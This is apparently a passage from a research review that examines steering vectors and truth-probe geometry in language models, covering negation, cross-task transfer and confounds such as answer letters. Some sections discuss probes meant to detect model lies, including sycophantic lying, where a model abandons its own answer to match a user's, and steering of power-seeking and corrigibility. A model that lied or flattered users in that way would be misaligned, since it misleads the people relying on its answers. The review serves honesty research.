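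A low cosine between two domains is weak evidence of a bundle if the domains also differ in format. Braun and colleagues' prompt types cover the same questions and the same behaviour, yet a researcher who treated them as domains and compared their directions would conclude that almost every behaviour is fragmented. Part of the difference between the directions probably comes from where Braun and colleagues recorded the activations. When the answer letter is already filled in, the model is about to write whatever follows it, whereas without the letter the model is about to choose one.

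High agreement can be just as misleading. When the prompts contained an instruction and no filled-in letter, a vector from only 10 pairs already had a cosine above 0.95 with the vector from 500 pairs, for most behaviours. This requires an average cosine of roughly 0.7 or more between single difference vectors and the steering vector, which is well above the 0.5 of the best behaviours with filled-in letters. Steering was no more reliable. Every positive prompt began with an instruction to show the behaviour and every negative prompt with the opposite instruction, so all the difference vectors shared whatever distinguishes the two texts. Agreement predicts steering when the prompt format is fixed, but a researcher can raise it by changing the prompts without gaining any control over the behaviour. (All the test questions had the same plain format, which, as Braun's thesis notes, may have favoured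 vectors from similar prompts.)

### Do the scattered behaviours look like bundles?

Judging by their names, myopic-reward (preferring a small reward now to a larger one later) is no more of a bundle than corrigible-neutral-HHH (accepting a neutral change of goal). The two datasets may differ more in their questions than in how specific their behaviours are. Braun and colleagues quote three questions from corrigible-neutral-HHH: whether the model consents to a replacement objective, whether it would consent to changing its goals, and what its verdict is on a new core goal. These are close to paraphrases, and similar questions should give similar difference vectors whether or not the model has a general concept of accepting correction.

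Some datasets seem to mix different behaviours. One tests whether a model believes that humans are not watching it. In a sample question about whether the model would say that it can pursue its goals better in secret, "Yes" counts as showing the belief. But a model could, without contradiction, find secrecy useful and still think that someone is watching. If other questions are directly about surveillance, the dataset contains two behaviours under one name because of careless question writing, rather than anything about the model.

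A bundle of perpendicular directions also fails to explain why steering pushes some examples the wrong way. In the constructed example with four such directions, the steering vector had a positive component along each of them. If the effect on an answer depends on the component along that example's own direction, the vector should push every example weakly in the right direction. For some examples to move the wrong way, either the bundle must contain directions that partly oppose each other, or the vector must also affect the answer in a way unrelated to the behaviour.

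The answer letters can make steering uneven. The datasets randomise whether (A) or (B) shows the behaviour, and Tan and colleagues balanced the two when they computed their vectors. They still found that models were easier to steer towards one letter than the other. The favoured letter was B in corrigible-neutral-HHH and A in a dataset about self-awareness. Where the answers were "Yes" and "No", models were usually easier to steer towards "Yes". Suppose a vector raises the behaviour's answer by 1 relative to the alternative, and also raises B by 2 relative to A. Questions where B shows the behaviour then gain 3, and those where A shows it lose 1. Steering works on average but backfires on half the questions, and its effects form two groups even though only one behaviour is involved. Tan and colleagues found that letters and words accounted for much of the variation in some datasets, but in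 others most of it remained unexplained.

Letters could also scatter the difference vectors. The two activations in a pair come from different letters, so their difference should contain a "B minus A" part for some questions and an "A minus B" part for the rest. For example, a behaviour might contribute the same vector of length 1 to every difference, while the letters contribute a part of length √3 at right angles to it. Difference vectors would then be identical for questions with the same letter order, and have a cosine of (1 − 3)/4 = −0.5 for questions with opposite orders. The letter parts would cancel when the differences are averaged into the steering vector, so each difference vector would have a cosine of 0.5 with it, about the value found for the most steerable behaviours. K-means would find two perfect clusters, one for each letter order.

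A researcher can remove this problem by asking each question twice, with the options swapped, and averaging the two difference vectors before measuring their spread. The letter parts then largely cancel within each question, and any remaining clusters have to come from something else.

### Clusters in the Curveball study

In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) looked for groups directly. They generated several thousand new examples for each of eight attributes and recorded activations in two small open-weight models, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Phi-3.5-mini-Instruct. Four attributes were behaviours tested by multiple choice (power-seeking, wealth-seeking, self-awareness and accepting correction), and four were traits of free-form answers (humour, rudeness, excitement and sadness).

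In the Llama model, Raval and colleagues ran k-means on the negative activations for accepting correction. They computed a steering vector for each cluster from its negative activations and the matching positive ones. These local vectors lay some distance from the global vector and formed groups. They concluded that different regions of activation space need different steering directions, and that a single vector is a compromise. They repeated the analysis for all eight attributes, and the groups tended to be clearer for the four behaviours than for the four traits.

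We would expect this result from a bundle, but it isn't strong evidence for one, because k-means also divides unified behaviours into clusters. Each local vector is an average over the pairs in its cluster, so the global vector is a weighted average of the local ones. If the local vectors fall into separate groups, the global vector will lie between the groups and away from each. The strength of the evidence depends on how much further apart the local vectors are than vectors from random groups of the same size, which Raval and colleagues don't report.

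Clustering the negative activations can also create differences between local vectors by itself. The negative activations in a cluster resemble each other partly because of features unrelated to the behaviour. If their positive partners lack those features, subtraction leaves them in the local vector. The answer letter is an obvious candidate, since every "A" answer is paired with a "B" answer. Splitting the data by letter would produce two groups of local vectors with the global vector in the middle. It would also explain why the groups were clearer for the behaviours, since only they used multiple-choice questions. Raval and colleagues shuffled the letters, which balances the global vector but doesn't stop k-means from sorting examples by letter.

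Raval and colleagues suggest that curvature could also explain why a single vector fails. Activations might lie on a curved surface, so that the direction from "does not show the behaviour" to "shows it" changes gradually along it. A behaviour could then be a single concept and still have scattered difference vectors, and k-means would cut the curve into pieces that look like separate behaviours. To measure curvature, they trained neural networks to compress activations into a few numbers and reconstruct them. For 500 random pairs of activations per dataset, they divided the length of the shortest path along the reconstructed surface by the straight-line distance between the compressed points. Many of the ratios were far above 1, and they differed between behaviours.

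However, the two distances are in different units, since one is measured in activation space and the other in the compressed space. If reconstruction stretched every distance fivefold, even a flat surface would give a ratio of 5. A large ratio therefore doesn't establish that the surface is curved, though a wide range of ratios within one dataset does suggest that the stretching is uneven.

The steering results are more direct evidence. Curveball steering maps an activation into a 20-dimensional space whose coordinates are quadratic or cubic functions of the activation's original values. It takes a fixed step there and maps the result back, so the same step shifts each activation differently. Raval and colleagues compared this with an ordinary steering vector. For the first four attributes, the table shows the increase in the probability of the behaviour's answer, in percentage points. For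 the last four, it shows the increase in a score from 0 to 100 given by another language model.

| Attribute | Phi, one vector | Phi, Curveball | Llama, one vector | Llama, Curveball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting correction | 2.1 | 93.4 | 21 | 17 |
| Power-seeking | 2.9 | 14.9 | 16 | 47 |
| Self-awareness | 0.6 | 25.4 | 14 | 24 |
| Wealth-seeking | 2.3 | 6.7 | 15 | 28 |
| Excitement | 90 | 90 | 41.4 | 37.9 |
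| Humour | 85 | 75 | 54.9 | 28.2 |
| Rudeness | 61 | 100 | 85.7 | 26.1 |
| Sadness | 85 | 100 | 15.4 | 19.5 |

Curveball steering did better in seven of the eight comparisons for behaviours. The exception was accepting correction in Llama, which Raval and colleagues used to illustrate the clusters. If different regions needed different directions there, a method that adapts to the region should have done better. For the traits, the ordinary vector was better in four comparisons, Curveball was better in three, and they tied in one. Rudeness was the most striking case, with the ordinary vector far better in Llama and Curveball far better in Phi. A trait could be nearly linear in one model and curved in another, but the reversal could also come from the details of the method.

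### Noise, mismatched pairs, curvature or a bundle

The studies rule out only one possible explanation for low agreement, which is noise in the steering vector from using too few examples. Braun computed vectors from random subsets of 500 pairs and compared them with the vector from all 500. For most behaviours the cosine exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. The overlap between the subsets and the full set inflates these figures a little, but a calculation also suggests that more data would hardly change the steering vectors. Even if single difference vectors have an average cosine of only 0.25 with their mean, an average over 250 of them should have a cosine of about 0.97 with the true mean.

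A stable average does not show why the individual vectors scatter around it. A mixture of four perpendicular directions in fixed proportions has as stable an average as one direction with the same amount of noise. The average vectors of the more steerable behaviours settled faster, but that follows from the higher agreement among their individual vectors and is not separate evidence for a single concept.

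The thesis also reports that the distribution of difference vector lengths had a single peak for every behaviour, and concludes that distributions with several peaks do not cause unreliable steering. This result covers only lengths, and the vectors in a bundle can all have the same length but point in different directions, as they did in the constructed bundle.

Mismatched pairs have the most direct support, since experiments have measured how letters and words affect steering, but these effects leave much of the variation unexplained in many datasets. Curvature would explain most of the Curveball results for behaviours, but so would a bundle, because a method that shifts each activation differently can steer along several separate directions as well as one curved path. None of these experiments removed the answer format, found groups of difference vectors in what was left, and then showed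 that a vector from one group fails on another. Some assistant behaviours may therefore be bundles, but this is unproven.

Uneven steering may not depend on scatter. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, took a model's final step, which turns its last activation into a next word, and applied it to activations from intermediate layers. How often this gave the right answer predicted how well a steering vector would work, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 across 24 pairs of simple categories in five models. Steering worked well for continents but hardly at all for odd and even numbers. On this account, a model can represent something as one concept, but a steering vector has no effect if its direction isn't connected to the words the model is about to choose. Billa mostly tested facts with one-word answers, and steering at the middle layer did nothing for these in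 Gemma-2-2B. It did work at that layer for refusal in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, so assistant behaviours may follow a different pattern.

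## True and false statements: negation, tasks and difficulty

Plain factual statements avoid most of the problems with the assistant datasets. People agree on the labels, every sentence can follow one template, and there are no answer letters to interfere. Most of the debate over whether a model has a single truth direction has also been about these statements. It began with negated statements and then spread to the answers models give on quite different tasks.

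### Probes that failed on negated statements

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) retested two methods for reading truth from activations in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. Azaria and Mitchell had trained a small neural network on labelled statements. Burns and colleagues had used no labels and looked for a direction along which a statement and its negation lie far apart. Both methods failed to generalise in very basic ways in experiments on the 30B LLaMA model, according to a companion post, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier lost roughly 20% of its accuracy on negated statements, according to the literature review in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025). Levinstein and Herrmann also argued that such methods would probably fail for conceptual reasons even if language models have beliefs.

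Marks and Tegmark published more encouraging results three months later, using simpler and cleaner statements. Their probes transferred better between topics in larger models. In the smallest model, LLaMA-2-7B, statements comparing numbers clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty", rather than by truth. Negation was still a problem in the 13B model. In its early layers, statements about cities and their negations separated into true and false along opposite directions. The two directions became roughly perpendicular some layers later and aligned only after that. Probes trained on both kinds of statement transferred better than probes trained only on affirmative ones, mainly because they did better on negated statements about other topics.

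Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal* (2024), proposed an explanation. In Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B and LLaMA3-8B, they found a plane in which true statements separate from false ones. One direction in this plane separates them whether or not the sentence contains a negation. Along another, the order of true and false depends on the sentence's polarity, meaning whether it is affirmative or negated. A classifier built on the general direction detected simple lies with 95% accuracy and more complex, realistic ones with 82%, which was 12 and 11 points better than an earlier method. (Bürger's online summary of *Truth is Universal* gives 94% and 95%.)

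### The algebra of negation

Let g be the general direction and p the one that depends on polarity, and suppose that they are perpendicular. In this model, the activation for a statement is an average for its topic, plus or minus each of the two vectors:

| Statement | Truth | General part | Polarity part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | +g | +p |
| Paris is in Japan | false | −g | −p |
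| Paris is not in Japan | true | +g | −p |
| Paris is not in France | false | −g | +p |

The polarity part is positive in both sentences about Paris and France, although only one is true, so it may have little to do with truth. It could represent the association between Paris and France, which a model can look up before it takes the "not" into account. Marks and Tegmark had suggested such a feature, which they called "close association". The likelihood of the text would behave similarly. In LLaMA-2-70B, a statement's log probability correlates with its truth at 0.85 for affirmative city statements but −0.63 for negated ones, because the model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country after "The city of Paris is not in".

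Subtracting false from true gives a difference vector of 2(g + p) for affirmative statements and 2(g − p) for negated ones. The factor of 2 doesn't affect the direction. Since g and p are perpendicular, the dot product of g + p and g − p is g² − p², where g² and p² are the squared lengths, and each vector has a squared length of g² + p². Their cosine is therefore

(g² − p²) / (g² + p²).

The cosine is 0.6 when p is half as long as g, 0 when they are equally long, and −0.6 when p is twice as long. A probe trained on affirmative statements points along g + p, so the gap between its average scores for true and false negated statements is proportional to g² − p². When p is longer than g, the gap is negative, and the probe does worse than guessing on negated statements because it systematically labels true ones false.

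Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, measured such a case in Qwen2.5-1.5B. A direction taken from affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative facts and 0.079 on negated ones. The cosine between the affirmative and negated directions was −0.415, so by the formula p is about 1.6 times as long as g. With equal noise in all directions, as in the constructed example, this cosine would give an AUROC of about 0.19 on negated statements, a weaker inversion than the one measured.

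Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements removes the problem, because averaging g + p and g − p leaves g. In Vicidomini's experiment, the general direction had an AUROC of 0.954 on negated statements. If a share q of the training statements is affirmative, the difference of means is proportional to g + (2q − 1)p. With the lengths of g and p from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a probe along this direction ranks negated statements backwards when q is above about 0.71, so one negated statement for every three affirmative ones (q = 0.75) would not be enough.

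The algebra may also explain a steering result that surprised Marks and Tegmark. Adding statements of the form "x is smaller than y" to training statements of the form "x is larger than y" made their probes more accurate on Spanish translations. Yet in LLaMA-2-13B it reduced the effect of steering with the difference of means from 0.71 to 0.26 (towards true) and from 0.79 to 0.53 (towards false). In this model, true and false statements separate along opposite directions for the two kinds of comparison, so p is much longer than g and mostly cancels in the average. The remaining vector may point in a better direction, but it is short, so adding it moves the activations less. In the 70B model, where the two kinds of comparison share a common direction, the extra training statements made almost no difference to steering.

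### What makes a direction general

Finding g is not in itself evidence of a shared concept. Any two difference vectors of equal length can be written as g + p and g − p, where g is half their sum, p is half their difference, and g and p are perpendicular. This works even for two unrelated domains. If their directions are at right angles, g and p are equally long, and a probe along g reads both domains as the joint probe did in the constructed example. Vicidomini's score of 0.954 was measured on new facts but on the same two kinds of sentence that defined g, so it would be possible even if affirmative and negated statements had nothing in common.

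The general direction has to work on data that wasn't used to find it. Bürger and colleagues trained a direction on simple statements about a few topics, and Bürger reports that it worked reasonably well on new topics, new types of statement and lies told in realistic scenarios. *Social Priors* (2026), a study of how descriptions of AI users affect models' trust and cooperation, found a general direction in a larger model, Qwen3-32B, using four sets of 354 statements: cities, Spanish translations, and the negations of each. It separated true from false perfectly among both affirmative and negated statements. On 200 other statements, its AUROC ranged from 0.94 to 1.00 across 15 fine-tuned models.

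g could transfer well without being a basic quantity in the model. In a discussion of *Truth is Universal*, a commenter asked whether g might be a combination of other features that could stop varying together on an unfamiliar kind of text. Bürger replied that this cannot be ruled out, because nobody can test every possible change of text. Marks and Tegmark noted that their own data, which consist of simple, uncontroversial statements, cannot distinguish "true" from "commonly believed". Bürger, von Klinski and colleagues later tested one such change of text by collecting 8,916 responses from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. Many probes did badly on these responses, especially when correct and incorrect answers came from the same character.

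### Layers and model size

A model may represent a statement's truth only after its first few layers. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of four small Llama and Gemma models, concentrating on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. From layer 4 onwards, probes trained on affirmative statements about cities classified new ones almost perfectly. On negated statements, the same probes' AUROC was close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, then rose to a high level by the middle layers.

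They also measured how much of the truth-related variation each direction explained. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction explained about 38% and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12 each explained roughly a third, and in later layers the general direction explained more. If these shares stand in for p² and g², the formula gives a cosine of about −0.6 at layer 7 and 0 at layer 12. Marks and Tegmark saw the same progression in LLaMA-2-13B, from opposite to perpendicular to aligned. This is consistent with a model that first computes whether Paris and France belong together and only later applies the "not".

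Bürger and colleagues analysed layer 12. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional subspace reflects a transitional stage rather than a universal property of truth directions, so a researcher could find affirmative and negated truth to be opposite, unrelated or identical in a single model, depending on the layer. The subspace is still a valid finding, since it explains why probes fail at the layers where it exists.

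Context produces a similar pattern. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) compared the truth directions of statements with and without added context in four models. The directions were roughly perpendicular in early layers and converged in middle layers.

The choice of layer also complicates comparisons between models. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* reports an experiment on six topics in which Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on the negated versions. They counted a transfer as successful if the AUROC was above 0.5:

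| Model | Topics with successful transfer |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 of 6 |

Bao and colleagues conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently, and that earlier failures came from the models rather than the probes. Four kinds of probe gave much the same results in all but the weakest models, which supports this conclusion. However, an AUROC of 0.5 is a low threshold for passing, and they tested only one layer in each model. In the 8B models they used layer 12 or 13, where g and p are about equally long. The expected AUROC there is close to 0.5, so small differences between topics would decide which ones pass. A few layers later, all six topics might pass instead of four.

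The zero for Llama-2-7B may have a different cause. At the layer where its true and false statements separate best, they separate clearly only for Spanish translations, so a probe transferred to the other topics had little separation to detect.

### Correct answers on different tasks

Statements about cities are a narrow test of universality. Later experiments mostly use correct and incorrect answers to questions, and test whether a probe trained on trivia can detect a model's arithmetic errors. In 2024, Orgad and colleagues made an early case that it can't. They trained probes on many different question-answering datasets and found that the probes transferred between tasks requiring similar skills, such as retrieving facts, but not between different kinds of task. They concluded that models encode several notions of truthfulness.

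Azizian and colleagues looked for the geometry behind such failures. They used seven datasets: three of general factual questions (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA), one of reading comprehension, one of biology and two of mathematics. Three models, including Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions, and another language model judged whether each answer was correct. For each dataset, they trained a logistic-regression probe to predict this verdict from the activation at the end of the answer. Probes transferred well among the three factual datasets, but the biology and mathematics probes transferred poorly to other kinds of question.

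Most pairs of probes had a cosine below 0.5, and only closely related pairs, such as TriviaQA and Natural Questions, exceeded 0.7. In the 3,584 dimensions of this model, two random directions rarely have a cosine above 0.05, so "near-orthogonal", Azizian and colleagues' term for the low values, is too strong for a cosine of, say, 0.4. The cosines predicted transfer to some extent. Their correlation with the loss of AUROC was 0.59, which accounts for about a third of the variation.

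Azizian and colleagues then trained sparse probes, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. The probes worked as well as before, but different tasks used almost entirely different coordinates. The overlap was above 30% between TriviaQA and Natural Questions and below 15% for most other pairs. This is weaker evidence of separate mechanisms than it looks, because sparse training selects somewhat arbitrarily among coordinates that carry the same information. Even two probes trained on separate halves of TriviaQA might not overlap completely, so the overlap between tasks should be compared with theirs.

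Their strongest evidence comes from training a probe on every task except the target. Performance dropped substantially for every task, as it did with four orthogonal directions in the constructed example. In another test, they restricted the probe to combinations of the other six tasks' directions but used labelled examples from the target task to choose the weights. It still did worse than a probe trained on the target without that restriction. This shows that the target's own probe relies on something the other directions don't contain, though it may still share a part with them.

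Another result is harder to reconcile with orthogonality. Adding up the seven probes' weights gave a probe about as good as one trained on all seven tasks together, and only slightly worse than the task-specific ones. Azizian and colleagues argue that overlapping directions would have interfered with each other, but identical directions would not interfere when added, and only opposing ones would cancel. Adding perpendicular directions should reduce performance much more than this. With equal noise in every direction, summing seven would lower a task-specific AUROC of 0.85 to about 0.65. The small loss suggests either that the directions share more than their cosines indicate, or that activations within one task vary little along the other tasks' directions.

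The differences between tasks may be partly due to how the answers were collected. Each question received one answer, so the correct and incorrect examples came from different questions. A probe could predict many errors just from signs that a question is difficult, such as an obscure name in a trivia question or several steps in a maths problem. These signs would differ between tasks even if the model had a single direction for "this answer is wrong".

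Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, avoided this problem by comparing correct and incorrect answers to the same question. For each of 50 questions, they subtracted the average activation of the wrong answers from that of the right one, then averaged these differences. They did this for ARC-Challenge (school science questions), the biology part of MMLU (a broad exam), and TruthfulQA (questions about popular misconceptions). In three of the five models, the cosines between the different tasks' average differences were all below 0.16 in absolute value. The highest values were 0.311, between ARC and MMLU in Qwen-2.5-7B, and 0.302, between ARC and TruthfulQA in Gemma-2-2B.

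The directions differ between tasks, but less than these cosines suggest. As with Azizian and colleagues' cosines, noise keeps even two estimates of the same direction from reaching 1. The paper gives the length of each model's average ARC difference vector relative to the noise in a typical dimension. For Qwen-2.5-7B this ratio is 14.9, or 222 when squared. Noise accounts for about 72 of the 222, because the average is taken over 50 vectors with 3,584 noisy dimensions (3,584/50 ≈ 72). Two directions from separate sets of 50 ARC questions should therefore have a cosine of only (222 − 72)/222 = 0.68. For Llama-3.1-8B, the same calculation gives 0.35. If the other tasks are about as noisy, the Qwen model's 0.311 indicates moderate agreement, and even the Llama model's highest cosine, 0.10, corresponds to a noise-free value of about 0.3.

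The cosine between two directions can be a misleading guide to whether they transfer. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the ARC and MMLU directions are nearly perpendicular, yet choosing answers by the ARC direction raised accuracy on MMLU biology by 20 percentage points over the usual method of picking the most probable answer. MMLU's own direction brought no improvement. The MMLU direction came from a small validation set of perhaps 10 to 30 questions, some of them borderline, so the low cosine may be due more to a poor estimate than to anything about biology.

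The difference between tasks is real on TruthfulQA, where the ARC direction improved accuracy by 5 to 13 points in the three smaller models and TruthfulQA's own direction improved it by 38 to 45. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the models represent factual correctness and "calibrated truthfulness" in separate subspaces. Another explanation, based on the same algebra as negation, is that both directions may share a component g for correctness and differ in the sign of a component p for sounding right. On ARC, the right answer usually also sounds right, so the direction would be g + p. TruthfulQA's wrong answers are things that people often say, and picking the most probable answer gave only 29% to 40% accuracy there, so its direction would be g − p. These two directions are perpendicular whenever g and p have the same length. If this explanation is correct, training on several datasets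 should recover g.

### Training on many tasks

*On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) gives the most optimistic account of such training. It describes probes trained on more than 40 datasets to separate a model's correct outputs from its incorrect ones. Adding different kinds of dataset greatly improved performance on new tasks and domains, while the number of examples mattered less. This would be expected if each dataset contributes the same truth direction plus its own irrelevant part. Adding datasets would then make the irrelevant parts cancel, while adding examples from one dataset would give a more precise estimate of its irrelevant part without removing it.

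Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, tested the idea on a smaller scale with the leave-one-domain-out test. They first trained a probe only on TruthfulQA and tested it on SciQ (science questions), CommonsenseQA and FEVER (claims to check against evidence). They then trained on three of these four datasets and tested on the fourth. The table gives the average AUROC on SciQ, CommonsenseQA and FEVER:

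| Model | Trained on TruthfulQA alone | Trained on three datasets, without the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| GPT-2-Medium | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| GPT-2-Large | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.39 | 0.81 |

If the directions were perpendicular, a probe could score 0.8 or 0.9 on a dataset it never saw only if the activations happened to vary together along them. At least some of these datasets must therefore share a readable signal in the larger models. GPT-2 gained almost nothing, but its size may not be the reason, because all the models below one billion parameters were base models, while all the larger ones had also been trained to follow instructions.

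The table doesn't show that all four datasets share one direction. The single-dataset scores always come from TruthfulQA, which may be unlike the other three. If SciQ and CommonsenseQA resemble each other, a probe trained on a mixture that includes one will work on the other, even if the remaining datasets contribute nothing. Comparing the mixture with the best single dataset would settle this. The same doubt applies to the 40 datasets, since a larger collection is more likely to include one that closely resembles a new task.

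Cho and colleagues left a fifth dataset, HaluEval, out of the average because its format is so different. The TruthfulQA probe had an AUROC between 0.18 and 0.47 on HaluEval, while a probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99. They report that the two probes' directions are almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.08 in absolute value. If noise were equal in every direction, a cosine of −0.08 would give an AUROC of about 0.43, so scores as low as 0.18 must come from activations varying together along the two directions.

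Azizian and colleagues found that training on all tasks except the target fails, whereas Cho and colleagues found that it mostly works. The choice of tasks probably explains part of the disagreement. Cho and colleagues' three target tasks all test knowledge with short answers, whereas Azizian and colleagues included mathematical problems. Cho and colleagues also supplied the answers, including paired right and wrong ones for TruthfulQA, so question difficulty was less useful as a cue. Nobody has run both procedures on the same datasets and models, so it isn't clear how much each difference matters. Ying and colleagues think a general direction exists and attribute such failures to recovering it incompletely.

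### Statements that take work to check

Mathematical problems differ from trivia both in subject and in how much a model has to do to tell whether an answer is right. Poulis and colleagues separated these two differences by varying the difficulty of statements within a single subject. Their factual statements are all about the locations of cities. The easiest statements name one city, and others add a negation or join two claims with "and". Harder ones require counting, for example "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". Their arithmetic statements contain one, two or three operations.

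Probes generalised better across subjects than across levels of difficulty. At layer 25, a probe trained on single-operation sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" had an average AUROC of 0.96 on statements about one or two cities, including negated ones. But it did much worse on sums with two operations, and worse still with three. Probes trained on simple city statements likewise failed on lists of five or six cities. They handled lists of two, probably because the model can check each city separately without counting, but their performance began to decline with lists of three.

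One truth direction applies to both cities and sums, which is hard to explain if truthfulness is a bundle with a separate part for each subject. The result fits better with a shared direction that represents whether a statement is true once the model has computed this. Probes also provide evidence for this interpretation, since they could detect the truth of simple city statements in early to middle layers, but the truth of sums and longer lists only much later. For the hardest statements, the model may not finish the computation by the last layer. However, Poulis and colleagues point out that their harder statements are also longer, so they cannot rule out an effect of length.

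Poulis and colleagues found that asking the model to judge a statement also changed the direction. They compared bare statements with the same statements preceded by "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the two directions were almost perpendicular, and at some layers a probe trained on bare statements transferred badly to the questions. But directions from differently worded instructions were closely aligned. Instructions also improved transfer from arithmetic to facts. With them, probes trained on single operations reached an average AUROC of 1.0 on simple city statements, and probes trained on two operations reached 0.96. As with Braun and colleagues' prompt types, a difference in format can be mistaken for a difference between domains.

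### Three explanations for a failed transfer

When a probe fails in a new domain, the two domains may have no direction in common, the probe may have missed one that they share, or the model may not distinguish true from false statements in the new domain. Training a probe on the new domain tests the last possibility. If that probe also fails, the failed transfer is not evidence about whether truthfulness is unified.

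This applies to several of the failures above. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for a text, the ARC direction was 11 to 27 points less accurate than choosing the most probable ending. Armstrong and colleagues took this as evidence that coherence and factual correctness have separate directions. But in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, HellaSwag's own direction was also worse than choosing the most probable ending, so the method had not found a signal for coherence. Similarly, with one of the instructions, a probe trained on sums with three operations had an AUROC of only 0.59 on new ones.

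Vicidomini tried to measure the effect of missing knowledge directly by comparing a single truth direction with an unrestricted linear probe on three sets of statements in Qwen2.5-1.5B. On 45 pairs of well-known facts, the direction had an AUROC of 0.938 and the probe 0.989. On CounterFact, a collection of often obscure facts, the scores fell to 0.792 and 0.854. The model correctly completed only 32% of a sample of these facts. On a mixture of CounterFact and TruthfulQA, the direction's score fell to 0.638, while the probe's fell only to 0.841.

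Vicidomini concludes that truth takes up more dimensions when a model knows less, because the AUROC gap between the single direction and the probe grew from 0.051 on well-known facts to 0.062 on CounterFact. That change is small, and it reverses if the AUROCs are converted to separations with the formula from the constructed example. The single direction then captures 67% of the probe's separation for well-known facts and 77% for CounterFact, so missing knowledge seems to weaken the signal without spreading it across more dimensions. For the mixture, the figure is 35%, where the model still has the information but one direction doesn't suit both datasets.

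If a probe trained on the new domain succeeds, the old probe may have missed a direction that both domains share, or the domains may have separate directions. Negation is the clearest case of a missed shared direction, because a direction learned from both affirmative and negated statements also works on new topics. Cho and colleagues' larger models are probably another case. The strongest candidates for separate directions are Azizian and colleagues' biology and mathematics tasks, where even training on a mixture of the other tasks did not help enough.

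It is unclear whether the probe fails on counting statements because the model can't judge them. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five reached 0.82. Poulis and colleagues argue from the higher score that the model must be capable of the task, so a lack of ability can't explain the failure. But that score shows only that the activations contain some information related to the right answer. The probe might combine partial clues, such as a rough estimate of how many cities are German, that the model itself never uses to reach an answer. Poulis and colleagues did not examine the model's own answers. Repeating the test only on lists that the model counts correctly when asked would show whether the shared direction fails even for statements the model can judge.

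## Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

A model could have one truth direction that works in every domain and others that work only in particular domains. Ying and colleagues call this the truthfulness spectrum hypothesis. A probe trained on one domain would learn a mixture of general and specific directions. It could fail on a second domain even though a general direction exists, or succeed even though each domain also has its own directions. Because the hypothesis allows both outcomes, transfer scores alone can hardly refute it. Ying and colleagues also tried to isolate directions at each level of generality.

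### The datasets

Five of their datasets contain ordinary true and false claims. Two more contain what they count as lies:

| Dataset | Honest example | False or lying example |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides | A triangle has four sides |
| Empirical | Paris is the capital of France | Berlin is the capital of France |
| Logical | 99 < 100 | 99 < 90 |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly | Peter Pan cannot fly |
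| Ethical | "This is wrong", about a wrong act | "This is not wrong", about the same act |
| Sycophantic lying | The model gives its own answer, which the user shares | The model drops its own answer for the user's |
| Expectation-inverted lying | A false statement, after a request to play a dishonest person | A true statement, after the same request |

Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the first four sets, about 1,200 claims each, starting with true claims and then making false versions of them. Each claim appears as the assistant's reply to "Please tell me a fact". Gemini made many of the false versions by inserting "not" or "no", so a probe could pick out many false claims by detecting those words. The 4,000 ethical examples come from an older dataset and don't have this flaw, because "This is not wrong" is true of some acts and false of others. Probes transferred well between the ethical set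 and the other four, so they must have learned more than whether a claim contains "not" or "no".

To test sycophantic lying, Ying and colleagues first asked the model science and mathematics questions from MMLU with no other text. They then put a short biography of the user before each question, for example a Stanford physics professor who believes that the answer is (D). They counted it as a lie when the model switched from its original answer to the user's. In the matching honest case, the question and biography are the same, but the user names the model's original answer. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe can't succeed by detecting agreement. It could still succeed by detecting that the user's answer differs from the model's own, which is not quite the same as detecting a lie. Llama 3.3 70B switched to the user's answer on only 8.5% of the questions, and did so more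 often when it was unsure of its original answer.

The expectation-inverted set labels a reply a lie if it departs from what the user expects. The user asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so a false statement does what the user asked and a true one does not. The true statement is therefore labelled a lie, though few people would call it one.

### Transfer between truths and lies

Ying and colleagues ran their main experiments on Llama 3.3 70B and repeated the key ones on smaller Llama and Qwen models. Their probe was a logistic regression on the activations at layer 33, averaged over the tokens of the reply. They picked this combination because it transferred best among the five truth types, which may inflate the scores for those types.

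| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any one domain | The same domain | Above 0.95 |
| One of the five truth types | The other four | High (0.99 from definitional to empirical) |
| One of the five truth types | Either kind of lie | About 0.55 |
| Sycophantic lying | Definitional truth | 0.60 |
| Expectation-inverted lying | The five truth types | About 0.28 |
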